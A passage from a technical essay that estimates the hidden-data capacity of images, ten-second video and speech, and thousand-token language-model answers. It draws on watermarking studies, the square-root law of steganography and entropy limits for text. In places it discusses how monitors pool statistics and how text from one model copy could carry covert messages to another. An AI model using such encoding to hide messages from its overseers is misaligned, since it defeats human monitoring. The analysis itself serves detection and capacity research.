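A high PSNR does not guarantee that nobody would notice the change, although all of these capacities depend on that assumption. Brightening one square of 10 by 10 pixels in the mid-grey picture by 50 levels makes the square obvious, but it covers so little of the picture that the PSNR is 42.3 decibels, which is within the limit. Brightening the entire picture by 3 levels gives only 38.6 decibels, although few people would see any difference. A count based on PSNR therefore includes some pictures that viewers would reject and leaves out others that they would accept.

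Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, argue that this causes trouble in practice. Designers who train a system to keep the average pixel difference low can end up with waves or blobs in a clear sky. Souček and colleagues, who work at Meta, measured nine watermarking systems on 1,000 AI-generated pictures. Besides PSNR they used a score in just-noticeable differences (JND), where 1 means that 75 percent of observers would notice the difference from the original. Five of the nine are enough to show the disagreement:

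| System | Payload | PSNR | Predicted visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 bits | 53.7 dB | 1.07 JND |
| Pixel Seal | 256 bits | 48.9 dB | 0.34 JND |
| InvisMark | 94 bits | 46.6 dB | 0.26 JND |
| MBRS | 256 bits | 46.3 dB | 1.59 JND |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 bits | 43.3 dB | 1.66 JND |

Video Seal 0.0 has the best PSNR of all nine systems, with a typical change of about half a level, but most observers would still notice its mark because the damage is concentrated in small spots. InvisMark and MBRS have almost the same PSNR but differ greatly in visibility. The visibility scores are predictions from a model that Meta trained on an internal user study, so their accuracy depends on that study.

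*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of watermarks for images, audio and video, cites this criticism and adds that viewers also spot patterns when they switch between the original and the marked picture. It therefore reports PSNR together with measures that model human vision.

### What viewers noticed when tested

Gowal and colleagues had people look for visible flaws in pictures with and without watermarks. They generated 1,000 pictures of 1536 by 1536 pixels in 25 categories, including difficult material such as sketches, greyscale photographs and nearly uniform colour. Raters saw one picture at a time, and each system received 10,000 ratings, half of them for marked pictures. To check raters' attention, the researchers mixed in ten pictures with obvious flaws and dropped anyone who identified fewer than 70 percent of them.

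The score is the difference between the two flaw rates. If the rate is 5 percentage points higher for marked pictures than for unmarked ones, the watermark has spoiled at least 5 percent of the marked pictures. This design suits the question well because image generators produce flaws of their own, and the rate in unmarked pictures accounts for these. Google's system had the smallest difference, and StegaStamp, an older system whose watermarks survive many alterations well, had the largest.

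Overall, Gowal and colleagues saw little correlation between the computed measures and the human ratings. Video Seal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q, for example, scored well on the computed measures but poorly with the raters. Meta, a competitor of Gowal's company, used a different method and also gave both systems poor visibility scores.

Their general rule is to call a watermark invisible if the difference in flaw rates between marked and unmarked pictures is not statistically significant. With 5,000 ratings for each group and flaws reported in a fifth of unmarked pictures, chance alone could produce a difference of about 1.6 percentage points, so a watermark that added flaws to 1% of pictures could pass as invisible.

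A stricter test shows the original and the marked picture side by side. Google's developers do this among themselves, with zoom allowed, and aim for 50 percent correct answers, give or take 10 points. They know what their own marks tend to look like, which makes it harder for a mark to pass. In a test of this kind, trained raters could pick out the marks of every system except Google's. Google was testing its own product, which it had tuned on such comparisons, so its lead over the others is less informative than how easily the raters found the other marks. Reviewers of AI pictures seldom have an unmarked copy for comparison, and without one the same marks are much harder to find.

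These studies cover payloads of 32 to 256 bits. The figure of 456,509 bits is based on PSNR alone, and the plain grey picture that maximises it is a poor place to hide changes from people. Gowal and colleagues found nearly uniform pictures so difficult to mark invisibly that they suggest leaving some unmarked. A photograph of foliage can hold slightly fewer bits by the PSNR count but hides changes much better.

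### Changes of two levels can influence a choice

People can respond to a change without being able to point to it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) examines pictures altered slightly to make an image-recognition network mislabel them. The pictures measured 256 by 256 pixels, and in the mildest condition no colour value changed by more than 2 levels, the same limit used for the count of 456,509 bits.

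In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, for as long as they liked. One version had been changed to push networks towards the label "cat", and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. With changes of 2 levels, they picked the version changed towards that label on 52 percent of trials, where guessing would give 50 percent. A network that was not used to make the changes picked it on 85.3 percent.

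The effect is tiny but statistically reliable, and it was larger with changes of up to 16 levels. People gave different answers to the two questions about the same pair of pictures, so they cannot simply have been choosing the less distorted one. They seldom mislabelled an altered picture shown on its own, even at 16 levels.

An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reported that agreement between people and networks on such pictures was weak, varied widely and dropped to near chance once the researchers controlled for superficial clues such as colour. The 52 percent found by Veerabadran and colleagues is also near chance, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler changes and a more sensitive comparison, which let them measure a small effect that ordinary labelling would miss.

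A human choice that is right 52 percent of the time gives about 0.001 bits of information about which version is which. The network's choices are right 85.3 percent of the time and give about 0.4 bits each, several hundred times as much. It would take around 2,400 human judgements to distinguish a 52 percent success rate from chance, so a single reviewer would learn almost nothing.

The experiment measured a bias in people's choices and did not ask them to detect a hidden message. Its changes were designed to resemble features of cats or trucks, while an encrypted payload looks like random noise and would probably have less effect. Still, it shows that changes of 2 levels or less can influence viewers.

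### The square-root law

Andrew Ker, a computer scientist at Oxford, found that the amount of data a sender can hide in a picture at a fixed risk of statistical detection grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. A picture with a hundred times as many pixels can therefore hold only ten times as much hidden data at the same risk.

This is because larger samples make small deviations easier to detect. In the earlier example, each last digit in the picture has a 60 percent chance of being 1, while each digit of an encrypted payload has a 50 percent chance. If the sender replaces m of the picture's n last digits with payload, the expected number of ones falls by 0.1m. The number of ones also varies naturally from picture to picture, typically by about 0.49√n, so the fall stays within that variation only if m is at most about 4.9√n.

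With 196,608 digits, this limit is about 2,170 bits. A picture with four times as many digits has a limit of about 4,340 bits, so the safe share of digits drops from 1.1 to 0.55 percent. The divergence between ordinary and payload-carrying pictures leads to the same square-root rule. Each digit adds an amount proportional to (m/n)², so the total over n digits is proportional to m²/n, which stays constant only if m grows in proportion to √n.

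The law depends on several assumptions:

- The hiding method leaves some statistical trace, however faint. A sender who reproduces the ordinary statistics exactly escapes the law, as an image generator that hides a payload in its own random choices could in principle do.
- The warden knows the statistics of ordinary pictures well enough to recognise a small shift. A warden with a poor model of them might miss much more.
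- Larger covers are statistically similar to smaller ones. An enlarged picture breaks this assumption, because its additional pixels are mostly predictable from their neighbours.

Filler, whose doctoral dissertation includes a proof of the law, describes its conditions on the source of covers and the hiding method as very mild. The law gives how the safe payload grows with the size of the cover, but not how large the payload is, so Filler measures hiding methods by their "root rate", the payload per square root of the cover size. The root rate in the example above is 4.9.

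Experiments broadly support the law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three hiding methods against four detectors, using covers and payloads of various sizes, and the results followed the law closely. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* (2019) examined methods that use a picture's content to choose where to hide the payload. Ker's generalised version of the law did not seem precise enough for these methods at realistic picture sizes.

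The square root law also raises the estimate of how many bits could escape the 2001 detector of Fridrich and colleagues. Their detector could miss about 3,800 bits in the larger photograph they tested. The estimate of 330 bits for 256 by 256 pixels assumed that the safe payload shrinks in proportion to area. If it shrinks with the square root of area instead, the estimate rises to about 1,100 bits, which is about 1/400 of the 456,509 bits that the PSNR limit allows.

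Spreading a message over many pictures does not avoid the law, because similar results hold for the total across a set of files. If a monitor can pool the statistics of a million pictures from one model, the total that can be safely hidden in them is about a thousand times the amount for a single picture, not a million times. A monitor that checks each picture separately loses this advantage.

### Ten seconds of video

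A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. With each frame at 256 by 256 pixels, the same methods give:

| | One picture | 300 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Raw size | 1.57 million bits | 472 million bits |
| Five options per colour value, no processing | 456,509 bits | 137 million bits |
| Square-root estimate from the 2001 detector | about 1,100 bits | about 19,000 bits |
| Pixel Seal watermark | 256 bits | 256 bits |

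The figures in the first two rows grow 300-fold. The square-root estimate grows only 17-fold, which works out to about 64 bits per frame. Even that may be too high, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a detector can compare them. The watermark's capacity does not grow, because Pixel Seal puts one message into the whole clip.

People usually compress video before storing or sending it. At one million bits per second, the compressed ten-second file contains 10 million bits, so at least 93 percent of a 137-million-bit payload would be lost. Souček and colleagues tested their 256-bit mark on the first three seconds of 217 clips. After compression, a decoder recovered about 86 percent of the bits, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. When the clips were also cropped and their brightness changed, it recovered about 70 percent. If the errors are independent and evenly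 spread, the mark could reliably carry about 100 bits in the first case and 30 in the second.

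## Audio: ten seconds of speech

At a presenter's usual pace, ten seconds of speech contain about 27 words. Recorded at 22,050 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, they take up 3.5 million bits. Each sample is a number on a scale of 65,536 levels, and a change of one level is normally far too faint to hear. The last binary digit of each sample could therefore carry hidden data, 220,500 bits in total, without a listener noticing. That is slightly more than the last digits of the 256 by 256 picture can hold. The hidden data is just as fragile as the picture's, because saving the clip as an MP3 would scramble nearly all of it.

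Speech watermarks have to survive such changes. Published systems carry from 16 to 20,000 bits in ten seconds, depending partly on how one counts. Most of the evidence from human listeners is for systems near the bottom of that range.

### How loud sounds make room for a payload

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in pitch or in time, an effect called auditory masking. Someone who can hear a soft 1,100-hertz tone in a silent room will stop hearing it when a loud 1,000-hertz tone starts. The two tones vibrate overlapping stretches of a membrane in the inner ear, and the response to the loud tone masks the response to the soft one. A soft 300-hertz tone stays audible because it mainly moves a different stretch. Hearing also takes a tenth of a second or more to recover from a loud sound, so a faint click just after a handclap can go unheard. A loud sound can also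 hide a faint one that came a few thousandths of a second before it.

MP3 compression relies on masking. The encoder divides a recording into short stretches of time and narrow bands of pitch. For each band, it estimates how much noise the louder sounds nearby would hide, then rounds the values as coarsely as it can while keeping the rounding noise hidden. Each bit it drops from a value raises that noise by about 6 decibels. If a vowel hides any noise at least 24 decibels weaker than itself, about four bits per value are enough. At 64,000 bits per second, the ten-second recording shrinks from 3.5 million bits to 640,000.

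Rounding picks one value from many that would sound the same. A watermark can instead pick the value that encodes its message. Only some of the 2.9 million bits that compression saves are available for a payload, because part of the saving comes from storing predictable patterns in fewer bits, and a predictable pattern leaves a sender no free choice.

Pauses can carry little hidden information because they contain no loud sound to mask it. In *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore train their system to concentrate its watermark where someone is speaking. They also penalise the system when the watermark is too loud relative to the surrounding speech.

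Compression tends to remove the inaudible detail that watermarks use to carry information. *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) notes that older watermarks often hide information with much the same models of hearing that compression programs use to discard it. A perfect encoder would remove everything inaudible and leave no space for a hidden mark, but real encoders remove less. WavMark, a 2023 system, had at most 2.43 percent of its bits misread after MP3 compression at 64,000 bits per second.

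### Bits per second and bits per clip

Comparison tables usually give the capacity of speech watermarks in bits per second. In the *VocBulwark* table, Liu, Li and Yin (2026) list 16 for AudioSeal, 32 for WavMark and 100 for several other systems, including their own, which they also tested at up to 2,000.

These rates come from tests on one-second clips. *TriniMark* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines 100 bits per second as a 100-bit message in each one-second clip. Multiplying a rate by ten gives the payload of a ten-second clip only if every second carries a new message.

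| System | Listed rate, bits per second | Ten seconds, new message each second | Ten seconds, one message throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 16 | 160 bits | 16 bits |
| WavMark | 32 | 320 bits | 32 bits |
| TimbreWM | 100 | 1,000 bits | 100 bits |
| VocBulwark, usual setting | 100 | 1,000 bits | 100 bits |
| VocBulwark, highest setting | 2,000 | 20,000 bits | 2,000 bits |

The last column is often closer to how people use these systems. *Multi-Bit Audio Watermarking* (Lanzendörfer, Fearne and colleagues, 2025) puts one 16-bit message in each ten-second clip, or 1.6 bits per second. Li, Peng and colleagues used 16-bit messages in recordings that average six seconds. VocBulwark repeats its message throughout a clip, so a fragment is enough to recover the message. A ten-second clip marked in one pass would carry 2,000 bits. Reaching 20,000 would require marking ten one-second clips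 separately and joining them.

WavMark's 320 bits are also an overestimate. *Speech Watermarking with Discrete Intermediate Representations* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10 to 16 of its 32 bits per second serve only to locate the mark, which leaves 160 to 220 bits for the message in ten seconds. The paper's own system, DiscreteWM, marks very short frames of speech individually and holds up to 150 bits per second, so it can carry up to 1,500 bits in ten seconds without joining clips.

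*MelShield* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts bits per utterance instead. It tests payloads of 16 to 1,024 bits on recordings of one to ten seconds, which average about 6.6 seconds. At that average length, 512 bits is about 78 bits per second, so MelShield's "512" is a lower rate than TimbreWM's "100".

The 27 spoken words carry about 130 bits if each character is worth 1 bit, or 390 bits at the rate of 39 bits per second measured across 17 languages. AudioSeal and WavMark could hide roughly as much information as the words convey, provided the message changes every second. VocBulwark's 20,000 bits would be 50 to 150 times as much, enough for more than 400 words of uncompressed text at eight bits per character. A single 16-bit message holds only two characters, but it can distinguish 65,536 users or models.

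### What happens as the rate rises

Researchers usually rate the sound quality of watermarked speech with a computed score, most often PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality). PESQ uses a model of human hearing to compare a watermarked recording with a clean one. Scores run from 1 to about 4.5, and higher scores mean closer matches. A watermark's accuracy is the share of its bits that a decoder reads correctly, so guessing gives 50 percent.

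| System | Bits per second | PESQ | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteWM | 10 | 4.47 | 99.7% |
| DiscreteWM | 50 | 4.27 | 99.7% |
| DiscreteWM | 150 | 3.92 | 99.7% |
| TriniMark, with the DiffWave synthesiser | 100 | 3.13 | 98.4% |
| TriniMark, with the DiffWave synthesiser | 500 | 2.12 | 80.3% |
| TimbreWM | 100 | 4.04 | 99.98% |
| TimbreWM | 500 | 4.63 | 50.0% |

Raising DiscreteWM's rate lowers its sound quality but does not change its accuracy, averaged over clean recordings and seven kinds of alteration. Raising TriniMark's rate lowers both. If TriniMark's errors are independent, a bit read with 80.3 percent accuracy carries at most 0.28 bits of message, so 500 embedded bits carry at most about 142. At the lower rate, 100 embedded bits carry at most about 88. Embedding five times as many bits therefore delivers only about 1.6 times as much message.

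TimbreWM has the best PESQ in the table at 500 bits per second because it barely altered the speech, but its decoder did no better than guessing, so it conveyed no information. A quality score is of little use without the decoding accuracy at the same setting.

Designers can also raise the rate by accepting a more fragile message. In *WavMark* (2023), the speech-quality score PESQ was slightly higher at 32 bits per second than at 2 (4.32 against 4.21), but the average share of misread bits after various alterations to the audio rose from 0.08 to 2.35 percent. *MARC* (2026) uses 12 bits per clip because a longer message would leave less of the recording to carry each part.

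MelShield seems to avoid much of this trade-off, but its decoder has to compare the recording with a stored description of the unmarked speech. With the HiFi-GAN speech synthesiser, it read 99.65 percent of bits correctly at 512 bits per utterance, while PESQ fell from 4.29 at 16 bits to 3.54. A recipient without the stored description could not read the message, so these figures do not apply to a payload in an unfamiliar recording.

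VocBulwark needs no such record. With DiffWave, its accuracy stayed above 99 percent up to 2,000 bits per second, but structural similarity fell from about 0.85 to 0.80. This score, borrowed from image research, compares pictures of two sounds and is 1 when they are identical. Liu and colleagues had trained the versions for 1,000 and 2,000 bits per second to favour readable messages over sound quality.

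Liu and colleagues' highest setting, 2,000 bits per second, is also less robust than their summary suggests. They write that accuracy exceeds 98 percent after compression at 64,000 bits per second with either MP3 or Opus, a newer format common in internet calls, but their table lists 99.9 percent for MP3 and 85.6 percent for Opus. If errors are independent, the Opus figure leaves room for about 800 bits of message per second, or 8,000 in ten seconds. They assessed sound quality only with computed scores, so they provide no evidence of what people would hear at this setting.

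### ABX: which sample matches?

In an ABX test, a listener hears two samples, A and B, one with the watermark and one without. A third sample, X, is a copy of one of them, and the listener has to decide which. Someone who hears no difference will be right half the time.

Li, Peng and colleagues ran such a test with 20 listeners and 10 samples per system. Most systems carried 16 bits per recording, while TimbreWM carried 10. The team reports that WavMark, AudioSeal and its own system had similar scores, with marks that were close to imperceptible. It also reports that VoiceMark, which regenerates the speech instead of adding a mark to it, scored further from 50 percent.

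Their own mark is physically much stronger than WavMark's. It has about 1/16 of the speech's energy, compared with about 1/4,900 for WavMark, and its PESQ is 3.03, compared with 4.10. The ABX scores may be similar because the stronger mark resembles speech and blends in, as they intended, or because the test was too small to tell the two apart.

If every listener judged every sample, each system received 200 judgements. Chance could move the score about 7 percentage points either way, so a result of 57 percent would be compatible with guessing. But a listener who hears the difference in 14 percent of trials and guesses in the rest will also average 57 percent, so a test of this size can miss a mark that people hear that often. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 9,600 judgements.

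Averages can also hide a good listener. If one person in the panel of 20 always heard the mark and the others always guessed, the overall score would be 52.5 percent. A company that wanted to screen recordings by ear would want to find that person, so results for each listener would be more useful than the average.

### MUSHRA: how good does it sound?

MUSHRA stands for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". Listeners rate several versions of a recording from 0 to 100 while comparing them with the original. One version is an unlabelled copy of the original, and at least one is an "anchor" that the researchers have deliberately degraded. The ratings of the hidden copy show how high a perfect copy scores, and those of the anchors show how harshly listeners mark obvious damage.

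Lanzendörfer and colleagues studied music rather than speech. They recruited 40 people, who each rated five sets of ten-second clips after two practice rounds. The four watermarking systems they tested each embedded 16 bits.

| Version | Average rating | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden original | 89.2 | ±2.2 |
| SilentCipher | 86.4 | ±2.3 |
| Timbru | 66.3 | ±3.5 |
| WavMark | 58.5 | ±3.3 |
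| AudioSeal | 57.2 | ±3.2 |
| Anchor without sound above 7,000 hertz | 52.6 | ±3.5 |
| Anchor without sound above 3,500 hertz | 17.2 | ±2.5 |

SilentCipher, which limits how much it can distort a recording, came within 3 points of the original. It also had the highest average bit error rate on altered recordings, at 24 percent. Lanzendörfer and colleagues' system, Timbru, had the lowest, at 15 percent.

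The poor ratings for AudioSeal and WavMark may have little to do with their watermarks. The original clips had 44,100 samples per second, but both systems work on audio with 16,000, which cannot represent sound above 8,000 hertz. If the conversion removed the high frequencies, it would have degraded cymbals and sibilants even in clips that carried no message. These versions would then have sounded much like the 7,000-hertz anchor, and their ratings are only a few points higher than the anchor's.

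Earlier tests support this explanation. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), which introduced AudioSeal, describes a test of 100 ten-second speech samples, each rated by at least 20 people. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives the ratings for the two systems. *XAttnMark* (2025) used eight five-second samples of speech and music and kept the ratings of 12 of the 16 participants, excluding those who repeatedly failed to recognise the hidden original.

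| Test | Material | Original | AudioSeal | WavMark | Lowest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal's developers | Speech | 80.5 | 77.1 | 71.5 | 53.2 |
| *XAttnMark* | Speech and music | about 95 | about 91 | 88 | about 25 |
| Lanzendörfer and colleagues | Music | 89.2 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 17.2 |

AudioSeal scored about 4 points below the original in the first two tests and 32 points below it in the third, so a rating on its own is little evidence of a watermark's quality. The first panel gave unmarked speech only 80.5, which is lower than the third panel's score for music watermarked with SilentCipher.

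The gap between the ratings of a marked version and the original is more informative, but it is still not a detection rate. Suppose every listener notices that the marked version sounds slightly brighter, and half of them like the change while half dislike it. The two versions could then get the same average rating even though every listener could tell them apart. A gap of 3 points could mean that everyone heard a trivial flaw or that a few people heard a serious one. For AudioSeal on speech, the uncertainty of ±6.4 points is larger than the gap.

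### Reviewers seldom have the original

In both kinds of test, listeners have a clean copy of the recording. Audio reviewers, like picture reviewers, seldom have one, so they cannot check whether a faint hiss was in the original.

This makes an ABX test more informative when attentive listeners cannot tell a marked recording from its original than when they can. Listeners who cannot hear the difference with the original available would not recognise the mark without it either. But a reviewer with only one clip might notice nothing even when listeners can tell the two apart 90 percent of the time.

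VocBulwark adds its mark while the synthesiser is producing the sound, so the closest thing to an original is an unmarked clip that the same synthesiser makes from the same text. In a test closer to a reviewer's situation, listeners would hear marked and unmarked clips one at a time and say whether each contains a payload, much as Google's raters judged single pictures.

The synthesiser's own flaws would make that test hard. Li, Liu and colleagues compared recordings using mel-cepstral distortion, a measure of the difference in tone colour. On one set of recordings, DiffWave's unmarked speech differed from natural speech by 15.2, while adding a 100-bit mark changed the synthetic speech by 1.1. If a reviewer hears something slightly metallic in such a clip, the synthesiser is far more likely to be the cause than the mark.

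## Text: an answer of a thousand tokens

A thousand tokens of English is about 750 words, which an average reader finishes in a little over three minutes. Stored as plain text, the answer takes up about 36,000 bits. Flipping any one of these bits changes a character, which a careful reader will see as a typo, unlike a flip in the last bit of a pixel value or sound sample, which people don't notice.

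A payload in text therefore has to be carried by the choice of words. If "largely", "mostly" and "mainly" would all fit a sentence, picking one of them can convey information without the reader seeing anything wrong. The maximum size of the payload depends on how often the model faces such choices and how close the options are to equally likely. For an unedited answer, the limit ranges from about 360 to 3,480 bits in measurements on different models and tasks.

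A few characters, such as zero-width spaces, are invisible to readers and can hide data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that manipulate spacing, punctuation or layout from those that rely on language. A program that strips out unusual characters and spacing removes that kind of hidden data without changing any words.

Hidden information is harder to remove from text than from images or audio. Saving a picture as a JPEG or a recording as an MP3 scrambles most of the information hidden in the last digits of its data, but pasting an answer into an email leaves every word in place. Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, point out that someone could even read such a text aloud and the recipient could type it in again. Removing much of the hidden information requires changing the words, for example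 by paraphrasing.

Before language models could write fluently, most methods hid information by altering an existing text, for instance by swapping synonyms. Ziegler and colleagues cite one such method that hid 2 bits per tweet, and note that text generated from scratch can carry about ten times as much.

### A choice among four words

A language model does not pick words directly. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow's weather will be" and the model gives a probability of one quarter each to "pleasant", "mild", "fine" and "lovely". The program could settle the matter with two coin flips:

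| Two coin flips | Word |
|---|---|
| 00 | pleasant |
| 01 | mild |
| 10 | fine |
| 11 | lovely |

If two bits of an encrypted message replace the coin flips, a recipient who knows the table can recover them from the word. Encrypted bits look like coin flips, so each word still appears a quarter of the time. A reader who sees "mild" has no reason to be suspicious, and counting the words in a million forecasts would not reveal that they carry a message.

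Computers usually store each character of plain English as eight bits, the first of which is 0. Without encryption, the words for 00 and 01 would therefore come up too often, and a program that counts words could detect this.

In practice, the possible words are rarely equally likely. If the four words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy would be 1.75 bits instead of 2. The most likely word would convey only 1 bit, and each of the two least likely would convey 3. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on one word, so the choice of word can carry almost no information.

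### The entropy limit

*Distributional Information Embedding* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every word must keep its usual frequency and the recipient must be able to read the hidden message reliably, the maximum rate equals the entropy of the model's output. A text of T tokens with an entropy of H bits per token can therefore carry at most about T × H bits.

A model could write any sequence of T tokens, but nearly all the probability falls on about 2 to the power T × H of them, each roughly as likely as the others. Typical-looking answers come from this set, so they can encode at most that many different messages. He and colleagues also showed that long texts can come as close to this limit as one likes.

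Avoiding false alarms uses some of the capacity, because a recipient who might also come across human-written text could find a message where there is none. Keeping that risk to one in a million takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits per text, regardless of length.

The proof treats tokens as independent draws from a single distribution, although in real text every word affects the next. He and colleagues note that the result also holds for sources with such dependence, provided their statistics stay stable over time. H is then the average entropy of a token given everything before it. They also assume that the sender and recipient share some secret random data. A sender can exceed the limit by distorting the word frequencies, but this leaves a statistical trace.

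Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STEAD*, list an entropy of 3.48 bits per token for Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That figure is for full randomness, where the program draws every token with exactly the probability the model gives it. A thousand tokens then have room for

1,000 × 3.48 = 3,480 bits,

which is 435 characters at eight bits each, or about 70 words. Qwen2 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so if any token could follow any other, each choice would be worth 17 bits. The need to write sensible text removes four-fifths of that.

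Storing English at eight bits per character wastes space, because a good language model can predict most of the text. Norelli and Bronstein (2025) showed in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* that a meaningful text can be hidden inside a different, coherent text no longer than itself.

This limit already includes the condition that no statistic changes, unlike the 456,509 bits for the picture of 256 by 256 pixels. It is more comparable to the roughly 1,100 bits that the 2001 detector could miss in a photograph of that size. By that standard, an answer that takes three minutes to read can hide more than a photograph whose file is over forty times as large. The square-root law doesn't apply to the answer, so one twice as long can hide roughly twice as much.

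### Chat models leave less room

After a model's first training on large amounts of text, companies usually train it further to answer questions helpfully before offering it to users, and this narrows its choice of words. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the effect on 200 questions. The starting model, Mistral 7B, had an entropy of 1.70 bits per token. This fell to 1.52 after training on example conversations, and to 1.12 after training on pairs of better and worse answers. A thousand tokens from the final version, an open chat model called Zephyr 7B, can therefore carry about 1,120 bits. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the measurement used only the ten most likely tokens at each step.

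Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express the same quantity as a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. Its base-2 logarithm is the entropy in bits. One open model's branching factor for story writing fell from 4.05 to 2.17 during chat training. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, it was 1.28 on science and mathematics exam questions.

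| Model and task | Entropy per token | Limit for 1,000 tokens | Characters at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, full randomness | 3.48 bits | 3,480 bits | 435 |
| Story writing, before chat training | 2.02 bits | 2,020 bits | 252 |
| Story writing, after chat training | 1.12 bits | 1,120 bits | 140 |
| Zephyr 7B, answering questions | 1.12 bits | 1,120 bits | 140 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, exam questions | 0.36 bits | 360 bits | 45 |

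The exam figure is low partly because Yang and colleagues ran that test at a temperature of 0.6. At a temperature of 1.0, the drawing program follows the model's probabilities exactly, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. At the same 0.6 setting, the version of Llama without chat training had a branching factor of 1.31, or 0.39 bits per token, so chat training made little difference on these questions. The low temperature and the narrow task probably explain most of why there is so little room for a payload. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so the entropy is zero and adding a payload would require changing the answer.

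Some parts of an answer also have more room than others. Chat training can cut the branching factor, the number of plausible options, from about 12 to 1.2 at the very beginning, presumably because so many replies open in the same few ways. The branching factor then usually declines further as the text grows, since each sentence narrows what can plausibly follow. Ten short answers are therefore likely to have more room than one answer ten times as long. Surprising information, such as a message that part of a plan has failed, raises the branching factor again for a while.

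These are all open models released in 2023 and 2024, and newer chat models may be more or less predictable. The table suggests that the task and the settings can matter as much as the model. A thousand tokens could carry a short paragraph of hidden text if the model is writing freely, but only half a line if it is answering exam questions.

### When the recipient doesn't know the probabilities

In the weather example, the recipient had to know which four words the model could have chosen. A recipient with the same model and the whole conversation can work that out by running the model again, but someone who finds the answer pasted into a document usually can't, because the prompt is missing. Watermark readers normally lack the prompt too, so the entropy limit overstates how much information they can recover.

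Gilani, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *ArcMark*, worked out the limit for such a recipient. They assume that the sender sees the model's probabilities one step at a time, that the recipient never sees them, and that the probabilities at different steps are independent draws from the same source. The last assumption is unrealistic, but the proof needs it. Under these conditions, the capacity per token is

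R = max I(W; X), subject to Pr(X = x | Q = q) = q(x).

Q is the model's set of token probabilities at one step, and X is the token that appears. W is what the sender uses besides Q to choose the token, namely the message and a secret shared with the recipient. The mutual information I(W; X) is the number of bits X reveals about W. The condition requires each token to appear with exactly the probability Q assigns it, and the maximum is taken over all ways of meeting that condition.

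In the simplest case, two words are equally likely at each step, and every pair of words in the vocabulary is equally likely to come up. The entropy is then 1 bit per token. A recipient who knew the pair could receive the whole bit, but Gilani and colleagues calculate that one who doesn't know it can receive at most about 0.28 bits when the vocabulary is large.

A card game with the same mathematics shows what happens to the rest. A dealer draws two cards from a deck numbered 1 to 1,000, flips a coin, and shows a player the lower card if it lands heads or the higher card if it lands tails. The player has to guess how the coin landed. If the card is a 12, it is almost certainly the lower of the two, so the coin almost certainly landed heads. If it is a 510, it could easily be either, and the player learns almost nothing. On average, the player can guess right three times in four and learns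 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.28 bits, per round. A player who also saw the other card would learn the full bit.

A thousand such choices therefore carry at most about 280 bits instead of 1,000. With a smaller deck, the player learns more per round. Three cards give two-thirds of a bit, and two cards give a full bit because only one pair is possible.

The 0.28 figure can't be applied as a general discount to the entropies in the table, because real models sometimes have one near-certain next word and sometimes dozens of plausible ones. Gilani and colleagues describe the capacity for realistic probabilities as an open problem. Their theorem does establish that a text's capacity depends on the recipient as well as the writer. A second copy of the model that sees the same conversation could in principle receive more information from an answer than a recipient who has the key but not the conversation.

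Working systems carry less than these limits. Gilani and colleagues tested their watermark, ArcMark, with messages of 8 to 32 bits in 300 tokens, or at most about 107 bits per thousand tokens. They counted a message as received only if every bit was correct. By this demanding standard, a 32-bit message would succeed only 72 percent of the time even if each bit had an independent 99 percent chance of being correct. ArcMark recovered whole messages more often than its main rival, and its lead grew with message length.

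Making a hidden message survive edits reduces capacity much more. A language model's probabilities depend on all the preceding words, so changing one word can garble everything the recipient decodes after it. Qi and colleagues report that one system built to withstand changes carries 13.81 bits per thousand tokens with Qwen2, which is 0.4 percent of the 3,480 available. Their own system reached 84 bits per thousand tokens. It uses a different type of language model with 7.78 bits of entropy per token, so 84 bits is still only about 1 percent of the available capacity.

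### What "provably undetectable" means

Some researchers describe their methods as provably secure. The claim concerns detection, and it has two versions. One is Cachin's standard of zero divergence, which covers every possible test. The other, which Hopper and colleagues introduced in 2002, considers only tests that a computer could finish in a feasible time. Qi and colleagues use the second version. For every feasible test, they require

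|Pr(the test flags a text with a payload) − Pr(the test flags an ordinary text)| < negl(λ),

where λ is the length of the secret key in bits. The right-hand side is a "negligible" quantity, which shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other fixed power as the key gets longer. A test that flags 3 percent of ordinary answers must therefore flag very nearly 3 percent of the answers that carry a payload.

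Proofs of this kind usually work by contradiction. Ordinary text and text with a hidden message differ only in the source of their apparent randomness, which is a random number generator for the first and an encrypted message for the second. If some test could tell the texts apart, it could also tell the cipher's output from random digits. Cryptographers believe that nobody can do that with a good cipher, so they conclude that no test can detect the hidden message.

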